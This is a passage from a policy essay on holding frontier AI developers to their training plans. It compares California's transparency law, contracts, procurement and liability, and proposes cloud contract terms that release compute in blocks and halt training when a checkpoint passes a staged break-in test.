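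Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore penalize a company for breaking a promise to pause, but not if the company had already removed that promise from its framework.

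A contract could be stricter. A cloud company might agree to stop supplying a developer with computing power if an outside evaluator reported a breach of the training plan. When the US government buys AI services, it could make compliance with the plan material to its payments, as it now does for pathogen research. This would expose the developer to the False Claims Act even without a research grant. But the parties to a contract can usually agree to waive a term, and a cloud company that has invested in the developer may not want to enforce it.

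Liability takes effect last, after an accident, when an injured person could use the plan to show that the developer knew about a danger and failed to take the precautions it had described. The prospect of paying damages may make managers more careful, but a court is unlikely to intervene in a training run when a checkpoint fails a test. Liability also gives lawyers a reason to keep plans vague, so a reviewer would have to insist on specific thresholds, or a law would have to prescribe them.

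A binding commitment under Article 93 could do more than any other existing arrangement to hold a developer to a training plan. A contract could work faster and needs no new law, but it requires someone who wants one.

### Terms for the twelve-week run

If the imagined developer rents its computers, its contract with the cloud company could release computing time in three four-week blocks, much as NIH releases money a year at a time. The cloud company would supply the next block only after an outside evaluator had confirmed the test results. To continue, the developer would have to show that it had met the conditions, and nobody would need to win a lawsuit to stop it if it had not.

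The stop condition should be more precise than EcoHealth's. It could require the developer to halt training within an hour if a checkpoint succeeds in more than 5 of 100 staged break-ins, and to tell the reviewer within 24 hours. The plan would specify the test, the tools the model may use and who counts the successes. The evaluator would keep its own copy of the logs so that both sides would have records in a later dispute. The developer would resume training only with the reviewer's written agreement.

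A supplier could not stop a developer in this way if the developer owned its data center and so controlled the computing power. Applying the same terms to that developer would require a regulator with the legal power to order a halt during training.
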